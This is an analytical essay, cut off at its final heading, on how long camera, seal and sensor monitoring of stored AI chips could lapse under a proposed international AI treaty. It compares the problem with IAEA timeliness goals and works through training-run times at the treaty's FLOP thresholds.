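# How long monitoring of stored AI chips can lapse before custody is broken

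## Stored AI chips, the devices that watch them, and what a gap is

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The largest models need thousands of them and only a handful of companies can make them, so proposals for governments to limit AI training usually rely on tracking the chips. Under such an agreement, some chips would keep working under supervision. Others would be stored, and inspectors would rely largely on cameras, seals and sensors to know that nobody had moved them or switched them on. These devices sometimes fail because of a power cut, a dead battery or a camera knocked out of position. Any agreement would therefore need a rule for how long monitoring can lapse before inspectors can no longer assume that the chips were not moved or used. No such agreement is in force, and no such rule seems to exist yet.

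### Chips, servers and racks

Analysts usually measure the computing capacity of AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after NVIDIA's H100 chip. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP, individual calculations on numbers with a decimal point) per second in the 16-bit format common in AI work.

An AI chip needs other hardware to work. Manufacturers mount chips, often eight at a time, in a server, a metal case that also holds ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. Servers go into racks, which are tall cabinets with shared power and cabling. In some newer designs, the whole rack works as one machine. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 chips in one liquid-cooled cabinet that weighs more than a tonne. To train a large model, engineers spread the calculation over many servers or racks, whose chips constantly exchange results over a fast network.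 A thief with a lorry full of chips would therefore have to install, power, cool and connect them before training anything, which takes time.

### Why an agreement would leave chips idle

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California whose researchers regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise mid-sized ones, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The rule covers chips in the same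 place whether or not they are connected, so three eight-chip H100 servers stored in crates in one building would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses that need further study.

Several of the draft's provisions would leave chips idle. Under the broadest, if the Technical Body judges that its methods cannot show that hardware is free of prohibited work, the owner must power the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms must continually verify that it stays off. This could cover many machines, because Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for remote monitoring. They expect on-chip mechanisms that could withstand covert cheating by a competent state to take another two to five years to develop, and fitting them to existing chips might take one or two years more. If the two steps happen in sequence, a rack might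 stay off for three to seven years, and its cameras will fail at some point in that time.

Broken, surplus and retired chips make up another stock. Under the draft, they count as working chips until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without its permission. This rule is useful because a chip is easy to declare broken and hard for an outsider to check, and a dead server may still contain seven good chips. Chips typically last only a few years in service, so a country that keeps its permitted data centres running will steadily retire chips and have to store them until they are destroyed. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility, and servers waiting for their building to be finished are effectively in storage.

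An alternative to storage is to destroy any chips that cannot be supervised. Scher and colleagues considered this and acknowledged its main advantage, a longer breakout time, which is the time a group needs to get from starting on superintelligence to having it. They still prefer to keep the chips, because they think tracking is feasible and the chips have safe and valuable uses. That argument is weakest for chips that nobody may switch on, since they have no present use. Storage keeps open the option of using them once verification improves, and it probably makes the agreement more acceptable to the companies that paid for them, but it requires someone to monitor the chips.

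Watching stored chips well matters because they are hard to find once they have left. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They say it is unclear whether the services could locate one of 1,000, and they expect real difficulty below 100. A few hundred chips missing from a store might never be found.

### Three kinds of storage

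The steps a cheat would have to take depend on how the chips are stored, and they vary enough that a single rule would suit some stores badly.

*Crated storage* means loose chips or whole servers packed in crates, usually away from any machine hall. Hardware stored this way is the easiest for thieves to move. A few people with a van can take a server, but to use it they have to put it in a rack, cable it, and find power, cooling and a network.

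*Unplugged racks* are complete racks with their power, cooling and network disconnected. They may stand in a warehouse or in the hall where they used to run. Moving them takes lifting gear and a suitable lorry, and a liquid-cooled rack can't be used at a site without the right plumbing. But the servers inside are still installed and wired together, which saves a thief much of the assembly.

*Switched-off racks* remain installed, with power, cooling and network within reach. This is the cheapest arrangement for the owner, and the one the draft's power-off provision would most naturally lead to. A cheat could turn the racks on, run them in place and turn them off again without stealing anything, and every chip would still be where the last inspector left it.

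### What cameras, seals and sensors record

A camera takes pictures at fixed intervals or when something moves, and can show that a person entered a room or that a crate left it. A seal is a tag, wire or electronic loop that an inspector fixes to a crate, rack door or cable socket. It shows whether anyone has opened the crate, door or socket since, but not what they did inside. Electronic seals, unlike simple ones, can also log the time of opening. Sensors measure physical quantities such as electrical power, heat or network traffic. A power meter on the supply to a rack that is supposed to be switched off would register a training run that a camera might show only as a few small lights.

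The draft lists possible monitoring methods, including tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and in-person inspectors. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also describes inspectors counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure declared chips stay in their data centres. None of this equipment is unusual. According to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, collects data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place.

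Inspectors can also watch the exits instead of the goods. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could monitor the perimeter and gate continuously, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile and, in some cases, X-ray it. This approach would only partly work for a chip store, because an eight-chip server fits in the back of a van, so a guard at the gate would have to examine far smaller loads.

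### Outage, gap and custody break

A device can fail without the inspectors losing track of any chips. Suppose a storeroom holds servers in unsealed crates and has no power supply that could run the servers. One camera covers the crates and another covers the only door. At 02:00 the camera over the crates fails. This is an *outage*, the failure of one device, and it matters little because no crate can leave without passing the door camera. At 05:00 a power cut stops the door camera too, and both cameras come back at 11:00. The six hours when no device covers the chips are a *monitoring gap*.

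Whether the gap matters depends on the *gap limit*, the longest gap the parties have agreed to tolerate. Suppose the limit is 24 hours, a figure invented for this example. Six hours fall within it, so the inspectors may go on presuming that the servers are in place and unused. If the power had stayed off until Wednesday, the gap would have exceeded the limit and become a *custody break*. A custody break does not prove that anybody cheated, but it means the inspectors have lost *continuity of knowledge*, the safeguards term for an unbroken record that an item is the one somebody verified earlier and that nobody has moved or altered it. They have to restore it some other way, for instance by opening the crates and checking serial numbers.

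In practice, the start and end of a gap are harder to determine than in the example. If a camera takes a picture every ten minutes and took its last good one at 04:52, the gap starts at 04:52. The gap ends with the next evidence that inspectors have reason to trust, and a camera that has just recovered from an unexplained failure may not provide any until someone has examined it. The six-hour gap in the example could then last as long as an inspector takes to arrive.

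The kind of storage also matters. If the same room had held switched-off racks, the door camera would not have caught someone already inside turning them on. The gap would then have started at 02:00, unless a power meter was still running.

### The draft agreement's own time limits

The MIRI draft contains several deadlines, and it is tempting to borrow one of them as a gap limit. None of them will do.

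Each party must give the Technical Body an updated register of its chip clusters at least every 90 days, with the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The register is a declaration of what the party holds on that day, so chips could leave a store the day after one update and return the day before the next, and both registers would be correct. The register is useful after a gap in monitoring, when inspectors need a list to count the chips against.

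Parties must also announce any planned transfer at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors may observe the move. This helps a good deal because any movement a camera records without prior notice is an apparent violation. But the rule does not limit how long a camera may be off, and a party that intends to cheat will not send a notice. In an emergency, however, a party may move chips for safety or security reasons and notify the Technical Body as soon as practicable, after which the Technical Body verifies what happened. A fire or flood would justify such a transfer and could also disable the cameras.

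As an example of what accessibility might mean, the draft by Scher and colleagues suggests that a verification team could reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international service. The 12 hours exclude the time needed to decide to send a team and to fly it to the country, so an inspector who starts abroad may need a day or more to reach a remote site. If only a visit can end a gap, every gap at such a site will last at least that long, and a gap limit of a few hours would turn every full failure there into a custody break.

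The power-off provision requires that inspectors or approved mechanisms "continually" verify non-operation. Read literally, the word allows no lapse. Monitoring equipment that has to run for years cannot meet that standard, so every site would eventually break the rule, and inspectors would have to either accuse everyone or ignore it. Someone would have to decide how much interruption still counts as continual. The draft's articles on consolidating chips, monitoring their production and verifying their use do not decide this. They leave the methods to the Technical Body and much of the detail to annexes that nobody has yet written. Each member of the coalition's Executive Council (at first the United States and China) could veto the Technical Body's proposals. One advantage of this arrangement is that the parties could set a gap limit, and later change it, without renegotiating the treaty.

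### Other proposals

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a conference version of the MIRI paper under the same title in July 2026. That month the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario's policy programme, Plan A, a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two powers would first establish control over almost all chips and then move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side could send auditors. Other auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips went there too. The monitoring technology would need another one or two years of work. Like the MIRI draft, Plan A relies on each side monitoring the other's known chips in known places, so it would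 face the same problem whenever monitoring lapsed.

Other work deals with whether verification is possible at all. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it, and they think existing hardware would be enough for some agreements. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and lists prototypes, testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre among the things still to be built.

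There is no known published limit on how long the monitoring of stored chips may lapse, but one may exist. Plan A, for example, puts its technical detail in a separate verification supplement, where such a figure would naturally appear. Still, it would not be surprising if no one had set a limit, because the field is young and people still designing the cameras have had little reason to discuss what happens when one stops.

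### What the limit depends on

To set the limit, the parties need to know how long a cheat would take to act. The devices' record is not enough, because an inspector can use camera failure rates to estimate how many gaps to expect but not what a cheat could do during one.

Someone could remove chips, train a model on them and put them back before anyone looks. The *handling time*, H, is the time needed to remove, transport, install, dismantle and return the chips. The *run time*, R, is the time the chips need for the computing itself. A gap in monitoring shorter than H + R cannot hide the whole operation. If the chips are stored in switched-off racks, H is close to zero, so the limit on gaps depends almost entirely on R. R falls as the number of chips grows, at best by half for every doubling, so a large store needs a shorter limit than an otherwise identical small one.

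H + R works as a limit only if the whole operation has to fit inside one gap. A cheat could leave dummy crates in place of the real servers during one power cut, run the servers for weeks while the cameras showed undisturbed crates, and swap them back during another power cut. A limit based on H + R therefore needs some check, after each gap, that the crates still contain chips.

A thief who doesn't plan to return the chips only needs a gap long enough to get them out of the store. The shortest time in which a significant number of chips could be taken out is the *removal time*, and it may be far shorter than H + R. The parties would have to choose between a gap limit tight enough to rule out removal altogether and one that only guarantees they would learn of it while they could still act. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar choice for decades, and the closest existing answer is the IAEA's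 timeliness goals, its targets for how soon it should be able to detect a diversion.

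## What the IAEA's timeliness goals measure and what carries over to chips

The IAEA's timeliness goals come from the model agreement that states without nuclear weapons sign with the agency. It commits inspectors to the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from trying. It does not define "timely" or "significant". According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the job of defining these terms went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. The group proposed figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

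### From a bomb's worth of material to an inspection date

The current definitions are in the *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022), a reference work without legal force. They build on one another.

A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of a nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The figure allows for losses during processing, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

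*Conversion time* is the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built the plants, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. Its estimate excludes the time needed to move the material from the store to the plant and to do the final assembly of the weapon.

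An earlier edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes, defined *detection time* as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. It was supposed to match the conversion time approximately. The 2022 edition defines it more loosely, as the time available for detecting a step on an acquisition path, for example the time from the diversion to the end of the path. An acquisition path is any series of steps that would give a state one significant quantity in metal form.

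The *timeliness goal* is the IAEA's target detection time for each category of material. It determines how often inspectors check that nobody has suddenly removed a significant quantity.

The categories reflect how much work it takes to turn the material into a weapon. Direct-use material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. If it has been in a reactor, it contains intensely radioactive fission products and takes longer to extract. Indirect-use material, such as the low-enriched uranium in most reactor fuel, needs further processing to become direct-use material.

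| Category | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use | 8 kg plutonium; 8 kg uranium-233; 25 kg uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days for metal; 1–3 weeks for oxides, other compounds, mixtures and scrap | 1 month |
| Irradiated direct-use | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Indirect-use | 75 kg uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium); 20 tonnes thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

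The quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 glossary, and the goals come from the earlier edition that Cochran quotes. The 2022 edition has no entry for the goals among its safeguards concepts, but it still ties inspection frequency to them. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives the same one-month goal for unirradiated material that a state removes all at once, and a one-year goal for material that it removes gradually.

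### One significant quantity of plutonium

Suppose a fuel factory stores 8 kg of plutonium as pure oxide powder, which is one significant quantity of unirradiated direct-use material. An inspector verifies it on 1 June, and the state secretly removes it on 2 June. Converting oxide into metal weapon parts takes one to three weeks, and the IAEA puts pure compounds towards the lower end of that range. If the state has everything ready, it could finish the parts between 9 and 23 June, plus any transport time. At the next monthly visit, on 1 July, the inspector finds the powder gone. The IAEA has detected the removal after 29 days, which is within its goal, but the weapon parts may already have existed for 8 to 22 days.

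If the same plutonium were in spent fuel from a power reactor, inspectors would have a better chance of detecting its diversion before the state finished converting it. Cochran puts the plutonium content of such fuel at about one per cent, so 8 kg would be spread through roughly 800 kg of fuel, which the state would have to dissolve and separate behind heavy shielding. The conversion time is one to three months and the timeliness goal is three months. The inspectors' chance would be worse with plutonium metal, because the state needs only 7 to 10 days to convert it and the goal is still a month.

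### What follows when a camera fails

Inspectors aim to confirm every month that unirradiated plutonium is still there, whether or not the cameras have worked in the meantime. The timeliness goals therefore don't set how long cameras can be broken.

Cameras and seals reduce the work these checks take. If the seal on a can is intact, or a complete recording shows that nobody entered the store, the inspector can rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it. When a camera fails, the inspector can no longer use its recording to avoid a new measurement.

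According to the IAEA glossary, if somebody has compromised a seal or camera, or may have to, the agency should be told by the fastest means available, unless it has agreed otherwise. If the surveillance measures have unexpectedly changed from those in the state's detailed arrangements with the IAEA, the state must also send a special report, and the agency may hold a special inspection to verify it. An anomaly in the surveillance record does not necessarily mean that material is missing. Inspectors check by verifying the material itself, and they can do an extra inventory check between regular stocktakings to re-establish what is there.

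The glossary's entries on containment and surveillance do not specify how long a camera may be off. According to the entries, devices can regularly transmit data on their own condition, which lets the IAEA notice a failure early enough to fix it and still meet its timeliness requirements. Where material is difficult to measure again, the agency normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, which reduces the need to re-verify.

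Suppose the camera in the plutonium store fails on 9 June and the state takes the powder that night. On 1 July the inspector cannot rely on the recording, measures the cans and finds the plutonium missing, 22 days after it left. The IAEA has still met its timeliness goal. It can tolerate such a camera failure because the plutonium is still missing when the inspector arrives.

### The dispute over one month

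Cochran, a physicist who worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, accepted most of the IAEA's reasoning about conversion but objected to the resulting goals. He checked its conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal against the history of the Hiroshima bomb. Oak Ridge sent enriched uranium to Los Alamos in small batches until shortly before the bomb left for the Pacific, and he calculated from the shipping dates that the laboratory must have made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. A state with modern equipment could presumably do as well. Detection time was supposed to match conversion time, so he was puzzled that the goal for enriched uranium metal was a month. For oxides, he thought even the upper estimate of three weeks was generous.

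He had two further complaints about the numbers. First, the NRDC had argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, and smaller quantities could also shorten the conversion times. Second, a state that already runs a reprocessing plant, where workers extract plutonium from spent fuel, could divert separated plutonium in amounts within the plant's normal measurement error instead of stealing spent fuel, so the relevant conversion time would be weeks, not months.

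Cochran also thought that a month was too short for diplomats to stop the state, and that ten days would barely be enough for IAEA staff to write a report for the agency's Board of Governors, which would then have to take the matter to the UN Security Council. This weakens the case for cutting the goal to match the conversion time. If no response could arrive within ten days, inspections every ten days would not prevent the bomb either. They would catch the state sooner, which matters mainly if the prospect of being caught deters states.

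The main argument for the goals is deterrence. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting material, though it concedes that nobody can really measure the effect. On this view, inspectors can arrive after the metal parts are finished, as long as the state expects the world to know within weeks, when it would have at most a few weapons and would have lost the cover of a peaceful programme. The conversion times are also worst cases, and a state that had not built and rehearsed everything in advance would need longer.

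Limited inspection time is another reason. The model agreement requires the IAEA to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and it caps routine inspection of a sealed store at 50 person-days a year. That allows about four person-days per visit if visits are monthly, and less than one if they are weekly. Cochran himself noted that limited resources and resistance from member states kept actual inspections below even the existing goals.

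Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported that safeguards professionals already disagreed about how to define timeliness, how much of it safeguards needed, and whether effort would be better spent on detecting smaller losses. They wrote that many member states were coming to care more about assurance that nobody had diverted material than about deterrence through early detection. A government that mainly wants this assurance can accept getting it somewhat later if it is reliable.

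The defence makes a month seem a reasonable compromise, but it does not show that converting plutonium metal takes a month. It also depends on inspectors having other ways to notice a weapons programme, since a state that diverts plutonium still needs a hidden plant to convert it.

### Goals fitted to each state

The IAEA has come to rely more on this wider information. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, set the type and frequency of checks for each kind of facility. They were based on the assumption that inspectors could never rule out a state's ability to convert diverted material, whatever else they knew about the state. The discovery of undeclared nuclear material in some countries led the agency to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole, and in the early 2000s it began writing a *state-level approach* for each country.

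The IAEA started with countries where it had found no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear work. There it could inspect some declared facilities less than the Safeguards Criteria required, and the earlier glossary allowed longer timeliness goals. Such *integrated safeguards* covered 47 states by 2010, according to Kuperman and colleagues. Planners now work out how a particular state could acquire a significant quantity and set targets to match, such as the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The period can differ from one state to another, and the documents that contain it are internal. For states without a state-level approach, the agency still works mainly from the Safeguards Criteria.

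Kuperman and colleagues welcome some of this, including less predictable inspections, but they doubt that it justifies lighter checks at declared plants. Lighter checks assume that the IAEA would find any clandestine plant in the country and that the state could not send the material abroad for processing. They consider both assumptions questionable and list saving money among the motives for the change.

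The parties to a chip agreement would be in a weaker position to relax their checks. Rivals who had just signed would have no record of clean findings. Their wider information would also be poorer, since intelligence services might miss a small data centre. At least at first, the parties would do better to assume, as the older Safeguards Criteria did, that the other side has somewhere ready to use the chips.

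### The reasoning that fits chips

Most of the IAEA's reasoning carries over to chips. The counterpart of a significant quantity is a significant number of chips, enough for a training run that the agreement forbids. The counterpart of conversion time is handling time plus run time, H + R. The pessimistic assumptions also carry over, so planners should assume that the cheat already has a building with power, cooling and a network, has prepared the training data and has tested the software on other chips. H therefore excludes the time to build a data centre, just as conversion time excludes the time to build a plutonium plant.

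The two measures cover slightly different steps. Conversion time leaves out transport and ends when the metal parts exist, whereas H + R includes transport and continues until the chips are back in the store. As an invented example, suppose a cheat needs two days to remove the chips and get them running, ten days for the computing and two days to put them back. H + R is then 14 days, but the trained model exists after 12. An inspector who arrives on day 13 finds the store empty but is too late to stop the run, and one who arrives on day 15 finds every chip in place.

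A gap limit of just under H + R would therefore expose the operation without preventing it, much as the IAEA's month does with plutonium. Parties who wanted to catch the run while it was under way would have to shorten the limit by the time needed for dismantling and return, and then by some more to leave time to act. Cochran's worry about slow diplomacy also applies, since a ten-day run would be over before a formal complaint had gone far.

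Surprise inspections also carry over well to chips. The plan in the example works only if the cheat knows that nobody will come before day 14, and with short-notice inspections on random dates, the cheat could not be sure of that.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium that a state has made into weapon parts stays missing from its store for as long as it keeps the parts, so a late inspector still finds the shortage. Chips can be used for a training run and returned with only some wear. After a camera failure, the IAEA measures the material again. The equivalent for chips, a recount, could show that none are missing, but not whether anyone used them during the gap. To establish that, inspectors would need a trustworthy record of use, such as readings from a power meter that kept running.

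A trained model is also easier to keep than diverted plutonium. A model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If inspectors recover diverted plutonium, the state can no longer make a bomb from it, but the state still has the model if they recover the chips after somebody has copied it.

A smaller set of chips can finish the same run by computing for longer, whereas a state with 4 kg of plutonium does not get 8 kg by waiting. No fixed number of chips can therefore serve as the equivalent of the 8 kg, because the number that counts as significant depends on how long the gap in monitoring lasts. A table like the IAEA's for chips would need a row for each size of store.

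Engineers can also save a training run's progress and resume it later. A cheating party that switched on its stored racks for a day in each of ten gaps could finish a ten-day run, although no single gap was long enough to hide it. The IAEA faces a similar problem, which it calls protracted diversion, when a state removes material in many small amounts, and it allows up to a year to detect this. For chips, the parties would need to limit the total length of gaps as well as the length of each one.

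Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in liquid or powder form. Plants that process plutonium in these forms can never balance their books exactly, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. Kuperman and colleagues calculate that accounting at a reprocessing plant handling 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year could reliably detect a plutonium loss only if it was at least 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, like fuel assemblies. The IAEA expects the books for such items to balance to zero, so somebody must explain even one missing chip.

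Kuperman and colleagues regard cameras and seals as a useful complement to material accounting, but not a substitute for it. In a chip store, counting is very good at detecting theft but almost no help in detecting that someone has used a chip and returned it, so cameras, seals and power meters provide the main evidence about covert use. A gap in their record is therefore more serious than it would be in a plutonium store.

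### Borrowing

The IAEA lists borrowing among the ways to hide a diversion. A state that has taken material from one facility brings in similar material from another during an inspection, so that inspectors count the same material twice. The agency counters this by inspecting several facilities at the same time or within a short period. At fuel fabrication plants, it can instead combine random short-notice inspections with declarations that the operator regularly sends to a secure electronic mailbox, so that inspectors have a recent account to check against.

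The trick would work with chips too. Suppose an owner has two stores a few hours' drive apart and has secretly sent 50 servers from the first to a hidden data centre. The owner could bring in 50 servers from the second store before inspectors count the first, then return them before inspectors count the second. Under the model agreement, a state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plutonium facility, and a chip owner with the same notice would have time for the drive. Counting both stores on the same day would expose the shortage. So would comparing serial numbers with the register, unless the owner had also faked the labels. Dummy servers, like the dummy fuel assemblies on the IAEA's list, could also hide the shortage unless inspectors opened some cases.

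Chips can also be borrowed in a way that has no close nuclear parallel. The owner can take chips out of the store, train a model and return them before the count, so that no store is short. In the nuclear case, borrowing hides a theft that has already happened, and counting enough stores at the same time will reveal it. With chips, the borrowing is itself the violation, so inspectors have to catch it while the chips are away or find evidence afterwards that somebody used them.

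Both kinds of borrowing are easier when monitoring fails at the right moment. An owner can move servers between two stores unseen only if monitoring lapses at both, so inspectors should review gaps across all of an owner's stores together. Two short gaps at different stores in the same week may matter more than one long gap at a single store.

### One month applied to a chip store

The drafters of a chip agreement might still want to copy the IAEA's one-month timeliness goal, since it is well known and governments already accept it. The month could mean two different things.

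A month between counts would be defensible. Inspectors would visit each store, check serial numbers and open a sample of the crates, while cameras and seals covered the time between visits. A thief who left dummies behind would have a few weeks before the next count.

A month would be far too long a gap limit for any large store. The figures here are illustrative arithmetic, not published estimates. They assume that a chip trains at a third of its peak speed and that the forbidden run is 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. One H100 would then perform about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP in 30 days, so about 1,200 of them in switched-off racks would complete the run within the month. A store of 10,000 would complete it in three and a half days and could do eight such runs in the month. Putting the chips in crates would not help much. If removing, installing and returning them took ten days (also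 an invented figure), the cheat would have 20 days to compute and would need about 1,750 chips instead of 1,200.

For a small store, the same one-month limit could be stricter than necessary. A hundred H100s would need nearly a year for the run, so a five-week camera failure could have hidden only about a tenth of it. If inspectors could show by a count that all the chips were still there, they would have little reason to treat such a gap as a custody break. Kuperman and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms at nuclear plants can lead operators to ignore the detection systems or even switch them off. If inspectors declared a custody break after every harmless failure, people might likewise stop taking the declarations seriously.

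## How much covert computing a gap must not hide

A ten-hour gap at a store of 10,000 AI chips is long enough to train a small model but far too short to train one of the largest. To set a gap limit, the parties must first agree which forbidden training run it should rule out and how many chips could be used for it. The MIRI draft already forbids some runs, so its thresholds are a good starting point.

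### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, anyone may do a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the Technical Body. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over the code and data in advance, and inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing at the site. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Post-training, which is further training of a model after its main run (pre-training), has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.

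MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these numbers. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Developers can estimate a training run's FLOP beforehand, and inspectors can check the total from outside by monitoring the chips. MIRI accepts that FLOP is a rough guide to ability, since good data and methods can make up for less computing.

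Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI concludes that the ceiling should be low. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars and uses less computing than the training of two strong models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). That margin also allows for better training methods, which reduce the computing needed for a given ability.

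The two lower thresholds have more practical reasons. Hobbyists are unlikely to exceed 10^22 FLOP by accident, and Scher and colleagues report that models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The post-training ceiling exists because developers have already published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many large models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They don't think governments could stop people using the published ones, but they think governments could prevent large modifications.

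The rule that owners must declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents follows from the thresholds. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to go undeclared could cross the lower threshold fairly easily but not the upper one. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight. MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

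### The objection that the thresholds are too low

A training run of 10^24 FLOP is small by 2026 standards. The non-profit research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an article in the Italian magazine *Internazionale*, gives a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) takes the same Astra figure from the *New York Times*.

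These are outside estimates, because the companies publish few details. Where a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers the computing from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose computing it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even with an error of that size, the largest runs would be hundreds of times above the draft's ceiling.

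The ceiling is also low compared with the thresholds in existing laws. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26. Neither law bans training above its threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above the European threshold. It reports that the first model above 10^26 was Grok-3 in February 2025, and that on current trends there would be about 30 by the start of 2027.

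A critic can fairly say that companies have trained dozens of models with more than ten times the prohibited amount of computing and no catastrophe has followed. The 16-chip threshold looks even stricter, because at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to match the computing used to train Grok 4. On this view, the agreement would forbid much harmless work and inspectors would waste their time on small clusters.

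MIRI does not dispute the comparison. It describes its thresholds as far lower than today's frontier and says that frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. It argues that the dangerous level is probably above the frontier, but nobody knows how far above. It also notes that people could keep using existing models, so they would give up less under the ban than it first appears.

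The gap limit is better based on what a cheat would gain. A party that already owns models trained with 10^26 FLOP gains little by secretly training another with 10^24 FLOP and the same methods. It would gain more if it had developed better methods in secret, or if the run was a test for something larger. The parties could therefore ban training above 10^24 FLOP but design the gap limit around a bigger run, much as the IAEA forbids any diversion but plans its inspections around a significant quantity.

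The draft makes that harder to defend, because it presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A party that takes this presumption seriously cannot treat a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP as minor. The parties can also agree more easily on a number already in the treaty than on a second one. These are good reasons to start from 10^24, but the parties should know that every tenfold increase in the run they guard against makes it take ten times as long.

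### Calculating the run time

The run time is the size of the run divided by the speed of the chips:

R = F / (N × r)

F is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of H100-equivalents, and r is the useful FLOP per second each contributes.

The value of r depends on the number format and on how much of the time the chips do useful work. In 8-bit format, which is less precise but good enough for much of training, an H100 runs at about twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips train in 8-bit format at half their peak speed. The doubling and halving cancel out, so r equals the 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^15. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full towards its thresholds, so a cheat who switches to the faster format also reaches the ceiling sooner.

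The formula reproduces the draft's figures. Sixteen chips at this speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so they take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10^22 FLOP. Performing 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years.

The same calculation for larger stores gives the run times below. They are illustrative arithmetic based on the draft's assumptions, not published estimates.

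| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 11.7 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.7 days |

Even the bottom row is small compared with the largest sites. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. On paper, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 24 minutes and one the size of Grok 4's in a little over eight days. If such a site were switched off under an agreement, a gap limit based on 10^24 FLOP would be impractical there, and inspectors would need evidence of non-use that survives an ordinary camera failure.

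### How fast the chips would really run

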